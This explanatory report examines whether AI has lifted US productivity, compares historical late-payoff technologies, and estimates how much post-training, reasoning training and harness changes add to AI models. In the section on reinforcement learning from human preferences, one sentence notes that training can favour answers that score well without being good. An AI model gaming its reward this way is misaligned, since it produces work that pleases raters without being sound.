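In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, made the same joke about AI in February 2026. That week Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* that the gains had become visible. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports both views. Brynjolfsson calculated that American productivity grew about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice its 1.4 percent average over the previous decade. He wrote that the country was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase".

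He reasoned that the economy had kept growing while hiring had almost stopped. A revision had just cut the estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, and forecasters expected GDP to have grown at an annual rate of 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter. He also said that confirming a trend would take several more periods of strong growth.

The official figures turned out somewhat weaker. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first estimated that output per hour in the nonfarm business sector rose 2.8 percent between the fourth quarters of 2024 and 2025, close to his figure. A later release, summarised in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*, lowered this to 2.5 percent and cut fourth-quarter output growth from an annual rate of 2.6 percent to 1.5 percent. Measured by annual averages, productivity grew 2.1 percent in 2025, the year of the supposed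 take-off, which was slower than the 3.0 percent that CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs* gives for 2024.

US productivity growth was erratic in the first three quarters of 2026. Quartz (2026) reported an annual rate of only 0.3 percent for the first quarter, after a downward revision. The August edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported 1.4 percent for the second. Growth reached 3.6 percent in the third quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), though it was only 0.3 percent in manufacturing.

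Quarterly growth rates vary too much to show whether productivity has accelerated, so the change over a full year is more useful. Productivity rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That year includes the fourth quarter of 2025, for which Used Car News gave an annual rate of 1.8 percent. The average of that rate and the three for 2026 is only about 1.8 percent, so the Bureau must have revised some of the earlier quarters upward since publishing them. Further revisions could change the figures again, but so far productivity has not accelerated since Brynjolfsson made his claim.

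#### An acceleration that started too early

Syverson calculates that productivity has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, up from 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s. If that continued for a decade, GDP per person would end up about 7 percent higher than at the old rate. The timing makes the faster growth harder to credit to AI, because it began before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when spending on AI was still small relative to the economy. Syverson points out that Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses unusually often as the pandemic eased, which fits the timing better.

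Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a staff paper based mostly on work completed in June. They found that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appeared small so far and that the recent pickup probably had older causes. They still expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually.

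An early start does not rule out a contribution from AI now, because AI could have begun to raise productivity just as the pandemic's effects were fading. To look for this, Syverson compared the change in each sector's contribution to productivity growth between 2007–2019 and 2019–2025 with the share of its firms using AI, weighted by employment. Sectors that used AI more tended to improve more, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. Retail was the main exception, because it sped up a lot while using little AI. Leaving it out more than doubles the correlation, but Syverson warns that there is little statistical justification for doing so.

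Stephen Brown of Capital Economics finds stronger evidence in information and communication technology, where output rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell. According to Ma's report, he concludes that AI is making a large contribution. But this industry also sells AI, so its rising output may partly reflect demand for AI products rather than greater efficiency from using them.

#### Busy firms and unchecked work

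Productivity also tends to rise when firms are busier, since the same staff and machines produce more. Frey cites a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes this effect and shows growth of just 0.2 percent over a year. He describes it as labour productivity, but the page he links to covers total factor productivity. If the figure comes from there, it also leaves out gains from giving workers more equipment, which would explain some of the gap between it and the headline rate. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai in July that, by his calculations, total factor productivity was not behind the growth of 2024 and 2025 and was falling in 2026.

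These figures are evidence against the claim that the payoff from AI has already begun. They are much weaker evidence against the J-curve, which predicts poor measured productivity while firms are investing. Almost any figure from the early years is compatible with it. Syverson writes that even persistently slow growth would not show that AI was having no effect. That may be true, but then national statistics can't test the theory until much later, and today's weak figures are not evidence that a surge is coming.

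Frey has a separate reason for doubting that the surge will be large. Unlike a spreadsheet doing arithmetic, AI can produce plausible mistakes, so someone with expertise has to check its work. He calls this a "verification tax" and defines the benefit as the time saved in producing a draft minus the time spent making sure it can be trusted. Most of the benefit remains where checking takes little time, as in standardised customer support, but little may be left where it takes a lot, as in much legal work, until courts, insurers and professional bodies agree on what counts as adequate checking. That agreement would be another complement that takes a long time to build. The argument is weaker if models become reliable enough to need less checking or can do more of it themselves.

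#### What the model implies about 2026

Brynjolfsson's claim is hard to reconcile with his own model, in which measured growth exceeds true growth only after hidden investment has started to grow more slowly than the stock of hidden assets. Carollo and colleagues describe a stage much closer to the start of the process. Investment in data centres has surged and will probably rise further, and most firms use AI lightly or not at all. If hidden investment follows visible spending, as the working paper assumes, American statistics should still be understating productivity growth.

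He may have meant, more loosely, that early adopters' investments have begun to pay off while others are only starting. That may be right, and he observes in support that a small group of "power users" now do in hours what used to take weeks. But data centres belong to a few very large companies, while millions of others have to redesign their work, and nobody has good figures for how much of that they have done. Syverson considers it too early to say very precisely where AI is on the curve.

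In November, Furman thought that AI had so far affected the economy mainly through spending. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that building data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent with the accompanying stock-market boom. He believed that AI was also beginning to raise productivity a little, but called the signs "debatable and not large". In July he had suggested that AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity since 2019, which would be about one-thirtieth of the roughly 14 percent rise over that period.

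He is optimistic about what comes next because of the late-payoff argument. Firms use only a small part of what the models can already do, so there would be gains to come even if the models stopped improving. His central forecast is that labour productivity growth will rise from about 1.5 percent a year to about 2.5 percent, far below the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley expect. That would be a slope change, but a smaller one than in the computer boom of 1995–2004, when productivity grew by nearly 3 percent a year.

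## How common are late payoffs in other technologies?

Like the electric motor, steam power in Britain and computers in the United States spread for decades before national productivity growth clearly picked up. But steam engines and computers kept improving during those decades, so it is hard to tell how much of the eventual gain came from complementary inventions. Optical fibre and telephone wire are clearer examples, because the same glass and copper became far more useful after people changed the equipment attached to them.

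### Steam in Britain

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how many percentage points a year steam added to the growth of British output per worker:

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
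| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

For stationary engines in the last period, he multiplied their share of national income (2.2 percent) by the yearly growth in steam horsepower per worker (3.9 percent), which gives about 0.09 points a year. He then added the saving from cheaper power. Running one horsepower for a year cost £7.9 in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910, at 1900 prices. That saved about £38 million across 9.66 million horsepower, or 1.84 percent of GDP. Spread over forty years, the saving adds another 0.05 points a year.

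Steam's yearly contributions to output per worker add up to a gain of only about 1 percent by 1830 and roughly another 20 percent by 1910.

Watt's engines worked at low pressure and burned about 12.5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. (Crafts writes "per year", which must be a slip.) High-pressure engines needed about 5 pounds by the middle of the nineteenth century and 2 pounds by the early twentieth. Cornish tin mines, where coal was expensive, used high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century, but the engines did not pay in textile mills until the Lancashire boiler appeared in the early 1840s. Water power remained good value in the meantime. In 1830 steam engines made up about 1.5 percent of Britain's capital and supplied only as much power as water wheels.

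Whether this counts as a late payoff depends on what one calls a complement. A high-pressure engine is a better steam engine, so it improved the core technology. Railways are a more convincing complement, since they also needed track, signals and brakes, and they supplied about two thirds of steam's contribution at its peak. But Watt's engines were too heavy for their power to pull a train, so railway companies had to buy new engines, and railways did not make the old ones more useful.

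The length of the lag also depends on the starting point. Crafts first put it at about 80 years from Watt's engine, but the published version, Crafts (2004), *Steam as a general purpose technology*, puts the peak about a hundred years after the engine. Counting from the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway in 1830, the best period began after only twenty years.

Crafts did not try to measure spillovers, such as the gains from factories clustering together once they had cheap, steady power. He thought these spillovers were negligible before 1850 and possibly much larger afterwards. Including them would make the payoff larger and more concentrated in the later nineteenth century.

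### Computers and the Solow paradox

In *Computer And Dynamo*, David (1989) used the history of electrification to answer Solow's joke, made two years earlier, about computers and the productivity statistics. An observer in 1900 could have made much the same complaint about electric power. David advised economists to allow for a long transition from one way of organising production to the next.

David and Wright later estimated that the American economy of the late 1980s was about as far along in adopting computers as American manufacturing had been in adopting electricity at the start of the century. In 1979 computers provided about half a percent of the services that American businesses got from their equipment, and all office and computing machinery provided 1.5 percent. That share had reached 13.8 percent by 1990. They also blamed the design of the personal computer. Because it was a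 general-purpose machine, firms had to adapt it to each job, and its spread did not closely follow what particular workers needed.

Productivity growth eventually picked up. Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh (2007), in *Explaining a Productive Decade*, report that American output per hour grew by about 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995, 2.5 percent from 1995 to 2000 and just over 2.8 percent from 2000 to 2006. The surge began about 45 years after the first commercial computers and 15 years after the IBM PC. Few people expected this. The president's Council of Economic Advisers had projected growth of 1.2 percent a year from late 1995 to 2002, and the first official figures for 1995 and 1996 seemed consistent with that projection. Revised figures show that growth had already started to rise.

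The timing of the rise in productivity growth after 1995 does not fit a long wait for reorganisation very well, although reorganisation is the usual candidate for the complement. Examples include Walmart's computerised supply chain and Dell's practice of building each computer to order. Businesses using more information technology contributed about 0.6 points of the one-point rise. Faster productivity growth among the firms that made the technology, especially chipmakers, more than covered the rest. A large part of the rise therefore came from better and cheaper computers, which is progress in the core technology.

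After 2000, productivity grew even faster, although the contribution from computers shrank. Gains from reorganisation could explain this, but Oliner and colleagues found that computer investment no longer helped to explain which industries sped up. The largest gains tended to be in industries whose profits had fallen most, which suggests cost-cutting. They also cite case studies in which firms changed their working practices while installing computers, rather than many years later.

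There may not have been much of a paradox. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) reviews several explanations, including that computers were still too small a part of the economy's capital to have done much. Crafts goes further, using estimates in which information and communications technology added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, half of the total and more than steam ever added in Britain. Its contribution rose to about 1.8 points in 1996–2001. Computers were therefore already raising productivity before 1995, and raised it faster as they became cheaper. The boom lasted about ten years, and from 2005 to 2018 productivity grew by only 1.4 percent a year.

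### New gains from equipment already in place

In the 1980s telephone companies laid optical fibre between cities. Light fades as it passes through glass, so every few tens of kilometres a device called a regenerator turned the signal into electricity, cleaned it up and sent it on with another laser. A regenerator could handle only one wavelength, or colour, of light. To send a second wavelength through the same fibre, a company needed a second set of regenerators along the whole route. The fibre could have carried much more data, but the extra regenerators made this too expensive.

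In 1987 researchers at the University of Southampton and Bell Labs demonstrated amplifiers made from fibre containing the element erbium. A laser feeds energy to the erbium atoms, which release it as extra light when a signal passes. Because the amplifier doesn't convert the signal to electricity, it can boost dozens of wavelengths at once. This made it practical to send many streams of data over long distances on one fibre, each on its own wavelength, a method called wavelength-division multiplexing.

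A long-distance fibre typically carried 2.5 gigabits per second in the mid-1990s. In 1996 the American carrier Sprint began using equipment that put 16 of these streams on one fibre, for a total of 40 gigabits per second. By the end of the decade manufacturers were selling systems that could carry 400 gigabits per second. Carriers got the initial sixteenfold gain by replacing equipment at the ends of a route and in huts along the way, without digging up the cable.

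Some existing lines benefited less. A few carriers had laid a special fibre that kept a single signal sharp at the wavelengths erbium amplifies, but in that fibre several wavelengths interfered with one another. Early undersea cables had regenerators sealed inside them on the seabed, where replacing them was impractical. The sixteenfold increase in capacity also didn't produce a sixteenfold increase in value, because carriers laid a lot of new fibre as well, demand fell short of their forecasts, and much of the capacity lay idle after the telecoms crash of 2000–2001.

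Copper telephone lines had been in use for about a century before anyone found a way to send data over them at high speed. In the late 1990s the fastest ordinary modem could receive 56 kilobits per second. The main limit was the equipment in the telephone exchange, which passed on only the frequencies needed for speech, up to about 3.4 kilohertz. The wire itself could carry frequencies above a megahertz over a few kilometres, although they faded quickly and picked up interference from neighbouring wires.

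Digital subscriber line (DSL) service uses those higher frequencies. New equipment at the exchange separates them from the telephone call before it reaches the voice switch. The most common early version divides them into as many as 256 narrow channels, measures the noise on each and sends more data over the cleaner ones. This takes a lot of calculation, which became cheap enough for a household modem only in the 1990s. Early customers typically got 0.5 to 1.5 megabits per second, roughly 10 to 25 times the speed of a dial-up modem. The standard allowed up to about 8 megabits per second on short lines, but homes more than about five kilometres from the exchange often got little or nothing.

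Engineers had worked out the main ideas behind DSL by the early 1990s. Telephone companies hoped to use it to sell films on demand, but the trials did not lead to a large business. DSL spread only around 1999, when many households wanted faster web access, and by 2005 there were more than 100 million lines worldwide. DSL was a complement to copper wire, but its own success depended on another complement, the web.

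Nitrogen fertiliser is a similar example from farming. The German company BASF began making ammonia on an industrial scale in 1913, which made cheap nitrogen fertiliser possible. Traditional wheat could use only a limited amount, because with more nitrogen it grew tall, produced heavy heads of grain and fell over before harvest. In 1935, Japanese breeders released a short, sturdy variety called Norin 10. Its genes make it less responsive to a growth hormone, so the stem stays short and more of the plant's growth goes into grain.

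American researchers obtained the short wheat Norin 10 after the Second World War. In Mexico, the plant breeder Norman Borlaug crossed its descendants with local wheats that resisted disease, and farmers received the first short varieties in 1962. By Borlaug's estimate, the new varieties at least doubled the grain gained from the same amount of fertiliser, from about 10 kilograms per kilogram of nitrogen with the old tall wheats to between 20 and 25.

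India imported 18,000 tonnes of the new seed in 1966. Its wheat harvest grew from about 12 million tonnes in 1964–65 to 20 million in 1969–70, partly because farmers planted about a quarter more land with wheat. Yield per hectare rose by about a third, which is very fast for a whole country in five years, though some of that rise came from irrigation and greater use of fertiliser.

In all these cases, most of the delay came before the core technology had a usable complement. Once one was on sale, the gains spread within a few years because users could keep most of what they had. Carriers kept their cable, households their telephone lines and Indian farmers their land. Factory owners waited longer to benefit from unit drive, partly because it worked best in a new building.

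### The technologies that history leaves out

Historians study these cases because the payoff eventually came. Suppose a hundred inventions have disappointed their owners after twenty years, and ten of them later succeed. A history of those ten would make late payoffs look normal, but an investor who owned one of the hundred would have only a one in ten chance of getting one.

The broadest evidence on delays comes from studies of how long technologies take to reach different countries. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated that countries adopted 15 major technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) puts the average at 42 years for 25 technologies, and *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, puts it at 41 years for 31 technologies.

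These figures measure something different from the electric motor's forty years, though they are similar in size. An adoption lag ends when a technology arrives in a country, whether or not it has raised productivity there. The average also includes many poor countries that adopted late. In an earlier version, *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2008), Comin and Hobijn inferred arrival dates from the shape of each country's growth in use, which is steep at first and then flattens. They dated the arrival of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States and 1959 in Nigeria, 25 and 171 years after the first American steamboat patent. The median lag in that version was 35 years, compared with an average of 47.

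Lags also differ greatly between technologies. Fink and colleagues estimate an average lag of 119 years for steam and motor ships, 56 for solar power, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. Some of the very short lags are partly due to the data ending in 2023. Norway got the first 4G network in 2009, so no country could have shown a 4G lag of more than 14 years. Still, lags have probably become shorter. Comin and Hobijn found that technologies invented ten years later had lags about 4.3 years shorter, and the trend was almost the same before and after 1950.

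The choice of starting date can change a lag just as much. Fink and colleagues date the electric car to a General Motors prototype of 1973, which gives an average lag of 37 years. Companies were selling electric cars in the 1890s, and counting from then would make the lag more than a century.

More seriously, none of these studies can show how often technologies fail. Fink and colleagues chose major technologies that rich and poor countries had widely adopted, so their sample excludes inventions that nobody wanted. A fair test would start with a list of inventions drawn up when they were new, then follow all of them, including the failures.

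Some inventions pay off almost at once. Wilhelm Röntgen announced his discovery of X-rays at the end of 1895, and within months doctors were using them to find broken bones and bullets. They could do so because physics laboratories already had the tubes, high-voltage coils and photographic plates. Canadian researchers first treated a diabetic patient with insulin in January 1922, and insulin was on general sale the next year. The cotton gin also paid off quickly. An invention may pay off early because the complements it needs already exist.

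Other technologies never get the complementary invention they need, or get it and still fail. In 1847 Isambard Kingdom Brunel opened a railway in Devon that used air pressure in a pipe between the rails to push trains. The leather flap that sealed the pipe leaked, nobody found a good replacement in time, and the company gave up after about a year. Concorde flew passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but only two airlines bought it, and nobody made supersonic travel cheap enough for a mass market.

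A technology that looks like a failure may still pay off later. Someone surveying old inventions in 1990 would probably have called the electric car a failure, because light, cheap batteries were not yet available. The historical record therefore leaves out some technologies whose payoffs are still to come, as well as many that will never pay off. Late payoffs are common among technologies that end up transforming whole economies, but a forecaster cannot use these studies to estimate how likely a late payoff is for a technology that has so far disappointed.

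The table counts each lag from the date in its first column.

| Core technology | Complement | Lag | Size of gain | Step or slope change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watt's steam engine, 1769 | High-pressure engines, better boilers and railways | 80 to 100 years | Up to 0.38 points a year on British labour productivity growth | Slope change |
| Commercial computers, 1951 | Reorganised firms, alongside cheaper chips | About 45 years | US labour productivity growth up from 1.5 to 2.5 percent a year | Slope change lasting about ten years |
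| Long-distance optical fibre, mid-1980s | Optical amplifiers and wavelength multiplexing | About 10 years | 16 times the capacity at first, later up to 160 times | Step on each route |
| Copper telephone lines, 1880s | DSL equipment | More than 100 years | Roughly 10 to 25 times the speed of a modem at first | Step for each household, slope change across a country |
| Synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, 1913 | Short-stemmed wheat | About 50 years | Indian wheat yields up by about a third in five years | Step on a farm that switched, slope change across India |

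## How much has post-training added to AI models?

Telephone carriers could tell how much new equipment added to an optical fibre because the cable had not changed. Similarly, the best evidence on post-training comes from comparing scores when the pretrained model is the same and only what comes after pretraining differs. Such comparisons are scarce because AI companies usually change several things between releases and publish little about any of them. Much of the evidence therefore consists of estimates of how much extra pretraining would have produced the same improvement.

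### The main techniques

Instruction tuning is the simplest form of post-training. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model to predict those answers, just as it earlier learned to predict ordinary text. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used about 13,000 of these answers and went through them 16 times. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this took about 0.1 percent as much computation as pretraining.

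Writing a good answer takes longer than choosing between two, so developers also use reinforcement learning on human preferences. The model writes several answers to the same request, people rank them, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. The first model then answers many more requests, and the developer adjusts it to make answers with high predicted rankings more likely. This added about 0.2 percent to InstructGPT's pretraining cost. The reward model only approximates human judgment, so training can favour answers that score well without being good.

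Reinforcement learning on checkable answers replaces human judges with an automatic check. Suppose a model attempts a maths problem sixteen times and gets it right four times. A program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the steps in the four correct attempts more likely and the steps in the other twelve less likely. For programming, the check is whether the code passes its tests. The method works only on tasks that a computer can mark and that the model already gets right some of the time, because training needs correct attempts to reinforce.

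A model can also use more computation on each question. Users can prompt it to work step by step, or have a program collect many answers and submit the most common one. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers made the extra computation far more useful, because models learned to write long solutions, find mistakes and try again. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely used model of this kind.

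The last technique changes the software around the model, often called a harness, without changing the model itself. A language model only produces text, but a harness can treat some of that text as commands, such as running a calculation or opening a web page. The harness carries out the command, adds the result to the model's input, and repeats the process. It also controls how much of the model's earlier work stays in that input.

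### A common unit for different gains

Ten extra points on a maths test and ten on a reading test are hard to compare. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert both into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement from a technique. They take a model trained with compute C, apply the technique and record the new score. The gain is C′ / C, where C′ is their estimate of the training compute a model would need to reach that score without the technique.

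One of their cases comes from 2021, when OpenAI researchers trained versions of GPT-3 on school maths problems. They also trained a verifier, a copy of the model that estimates whether a solution is correct. The model wrote 100 solutions to each problem and submitted the one the verifier rated highest. A model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a verifier beat a model with 175 billion parameters and no verifier. Both were pretrained on the same 300 billion tokens, or word fragments, so their pretraining compute was proportional to their size. Davidson and colleagues put the ratio at 26, which implies that the smaller model actually had about 6.7 billion parameters. The gain is more than 26-fold, since the smaller model scored higher than the larger one.

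Training the verifier took little computation. It was trained on 100 solutions to each of 7,500 problems, at about 200 tokens each, or 150 million tokens in total. That is 0.05 percent of the number used in pretraining the model. But using the verifier took much more computation per question, because every question now required 100 attempts and 100 ratings. Those 200 passes through the small model need nearly eight times as much computation as one pass through the large one. By the usual rules of thumb for the computation needed to train and run a model, the large model would have required less in total after about 650 million questions. The verifier was therefore an efficient way to show that a model could do the maths, but less efficient for a product with many users.

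Davidson and colleagues extrapolate when no larger model is available for comparison. In another maths experiment, training a verifier on human marks for every step of a solution, rather than on the final answer alone, raised the score by 8 points. A model with 200 times more pretraining compute scored 20 points higher. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, the better verifier gave the same improvement as 200^(8/20), or about 8, times the compute. For one of Google's maths models, the same assumption gave a gain on a hard test equivalent to 1.2 million times the compute. Davidson and colleagues thought some of these figures were implausibly high and took them as a sign that the assumption had failed.

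### What the 2023 survey found

They sorted the techniques of the time into five types. The table gives one example of each.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining | Cost per use |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | More than 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
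| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on several tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | An agent that tries, tests and revises its code | More than 10 on a programming test | None | 80 times |
| Choosing among solutions | The verifier | More than 26 on school maths | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better data | Further training on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science tests, more than 67 on hard maths | 10% | Unchanged |

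Most techniques improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Their one-time cost was usually less than 1 percent of the cost of pretraining. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their data from the papers that introduced the techniques. Researchers presenting a new technique have an incentive to choose tests that favor it, and Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single figure. When they recalculated the gain from step-by-step prompting with data on newer models, it was smaller.

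The gains were also narrow. Toolformer could call a translation program but was not noticeably better at translation. Combining techniques also gave uneven results. DeepMind's AlphaCode, a programming model, solved 6.7 percent of problems before a series of six added techniques and 12.2 percent after them. Two of the six accounted for nearly all of the increase, and three slightly lowered the score.

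Expressing post-training gains as equivalent increases in pretraining compute can mislead, as InstructGPT shows. Instruction tuning improved people's ratings of its answers more than a 30-fold increase in model size did, and reinforcement learning then improved them more than a 130-fold increase did. Multiplying the two gives a gain of more than 3,900-fold. But the training aimed to raise these same ratings, and larger pretrained models were only slightly better at following instructions. When extra pretraining helps so little, matching almost any improvement would take an enormous amount of compute.

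### Estimates for reasoning models

The survey came out before models like o1. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published by the research institute Epoch AI about a year after o1 appeared, applied the same unit to them. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models against their pretraining compute. It then used the curve to estimate how much compute a GPT model would need to match o1's score, and divided that by the compute used for GPT-4o, the model o1 was probably built on. On a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, the gain was about ninefold.

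Two sets of maths problems and a pair of Anthropic models gave broadly similar results. The central estimate was 10, within a range from 1 (no gain) to 100. The range is wide because the curves rest on few data points and outsiders have to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. For the Anthropic pair, Epoch AI had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training.

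If that assumption holds, the pair also helps to separate the effect of training from the effect of thinking longer, because users can turn off Claude 3.7's extended thinking. Training and longer thinking contributed about equally. Because these gains multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain would be about threefold from each. Some of the gain credited to training probably comes from longer answers, though, because even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor.

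Reasoning training helped with more kinds of task than most of the techniques in the 2023 survey did. Epoch AI compared ordinary and reasoning models on the tests in its database and found essentially no improvement on only about a tenth of them. On most of the others, scores rose by more than five percentage points. The gains were largest in maths and programming, and small in writing fiction and guessing where a photograph was taken. The average over tests probably overstates the benefit of reasoning training, because test designers prefer questions with clear right answers, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers helps most with those.

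### Comparisons that keep the pretrained model fixed

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, provided a direct comparison in January 2025 that doesn't depend on fitted curves. It applied reinforcement learning on checkable answers to its pretrained model V3, with no instruction tuning first. The share of correct answers on a 2024 mathematics competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6 percent to 71.0 percent. The pretrained model was the same before and after, so the whole gain came from post-training. However, the model also learned to write much longer solutions during training, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of longer reasoning.

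A pretrained model can improve again when its developer finds a better recipe for further training. The Allen Institute for AI released OLMoE, a small open model, in 2024 and updated it a few months later. The average score on the institute's own evaluations rose from 35 to 48, with most of the pretraining unchanged. The first version had already been post-trained, so the 13-point gain measures the improvement in the recipe, not the whole contribution of post-training.

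Grok 4.6, which xAI released in August 2026, less than a month after Grok 4.5 appeared on the public leaderboards, looks like a similar case. According to xAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), scores rose from 54 to 65.9 percent on a test of long software tasks and from 15.7 to 26 percent on a test of command-line work. Gains on some other tests were only three to five points. However, xAI also gave the newer model a longer "supplemental training run" on selected data before instruction tuning and reinforcement learning began. The company says this gave the later stages a stronger foundation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of those stages.

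#### The same model in different software

Changing only the harness is the cleanest test, because the model's parameters stay the same. Some dramatic examples come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A player's score depends partly on how few moves it needs compared with people.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly on these games in July 2026, although it had recently solved long-standing problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the poor performance to the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest moves once the record of play grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deletion, so the model continued from a summary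 of what came before. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote a sixth as much.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, began using a second harness with the same two features alongside its standard one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the next model at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it thinks before acting:

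| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The headline comparison, 62.7 against 99.9 percent, takes the best score from each column, which mixes two levels of effort. The gain was about 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. More thinking helped a lot in the standard harness (apart from the odd result for no reasoning) but hardly at all in the adapted one, where scores were already close to 100 percent. In the standard harness, much of the extra thinking presumably went into repeating work the model had already done and lost. The run at maximum effort also cost less in the adapted harness, about $17,000 instead of $26,000.

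The pattern continued in November with GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3 percent on the standard harness and 100 percent on the adapted one. The first figure is from ARC Prize, as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and the second is from ARC Prize's *Results*.

These are real differences in what one model can do, but they overstate what users gained. OpenAI trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning, and the change brought the test into line with ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product, Codex, which already used both settings. ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a fair way to compare companies' models, and argues that a truly general intelligence should manage with it.

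A good harness also can't replace a better model. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol still scored below the average human tester, whose score OpenAI put at about 48 percent. GPT-6 Astra beat that score on the standard harness at each of its three highest effort levels.

### The growing cost of post-training

The techniques described in the 2023 survey used almost no compute compared with pretraining. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. Reasoning models then let them use much more compute for post-training with good results. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports that OpenAI used ten times as much compute for o3's reasoning training as for o1's, four months later.

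If post-training compute starts at 1 percent of pretraining compute and grows tenfold every four months while pretraining compute stays constant, the two are equal after eight months. Tripling post-training compute would then double total training compute, whereas at the start it would have added only 2 percent. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that such growth could not last much more than a year.

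Most companies don't disclose how their training costs divide between pretraining and post-training, but DeepSeek has released enough information for outsiders to estimate it. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* cites a cost of about $1 million for the reinforcement learning behind the reasoning model R1, or 20 percent of the cost of pretraining V3. DeepSeek later reported $294,000, or roughly 5 percent of its stated pretraining cost.

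A simple adjustment shows how much this matters. If a technique has a compute-equivalent gain of G and costs a fraction p of pretraining, its advantage over spending the same money on more pretraining is roughly

G / (1 + p)

For a tenfold gain, the advantage is 9.9 when post-training costs 1 percent as much as pretraining, 8.3 when it costs 20 percent as much and 5 when it costs the same. Post-training is no longer nearly free, but these costs remove only part of the benefit. The adjustment assumes that the gain is still tenfold. It also averages over past spending, while a developer deciding whether to triple an already large post-training run needs to know how much the next increase will add.

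GPT-5 is the best-known product of this trade-off. Epoch AI estimates that it used less training compute than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor, yet it did better on many useful tasks, including coding. As an illustration, $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older kind of post-training might give the same performance as $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of reasoning training, which would cut the total from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold saving in this example is taken from Epoch AI's rough estimate based on the science and maths tests, so the example is not independent evidence for that estimate.

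According to Epoch AI, OpenAI was too short of time to give GPT-4.5 the new training instead. Reinforcement learning on a larger model takes longer and needs more trial runs, the company lacked enough suitable training tasks, and it faced pressure from competitors to release something.

Much of the expense also falls outside the final training run. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, and it cites projections that OpenAI's spending on research compute would grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The older figures also leave out human work. The verifier that learned from marks on every step used about 0.001 percent as much compute as pretraining, but people had to mark 800,000 steps, which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds each. Some small models look cheap because they learn from the answers of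 a larger model that someone else paid to train.

### Does reinforcement learning teach or elicit?

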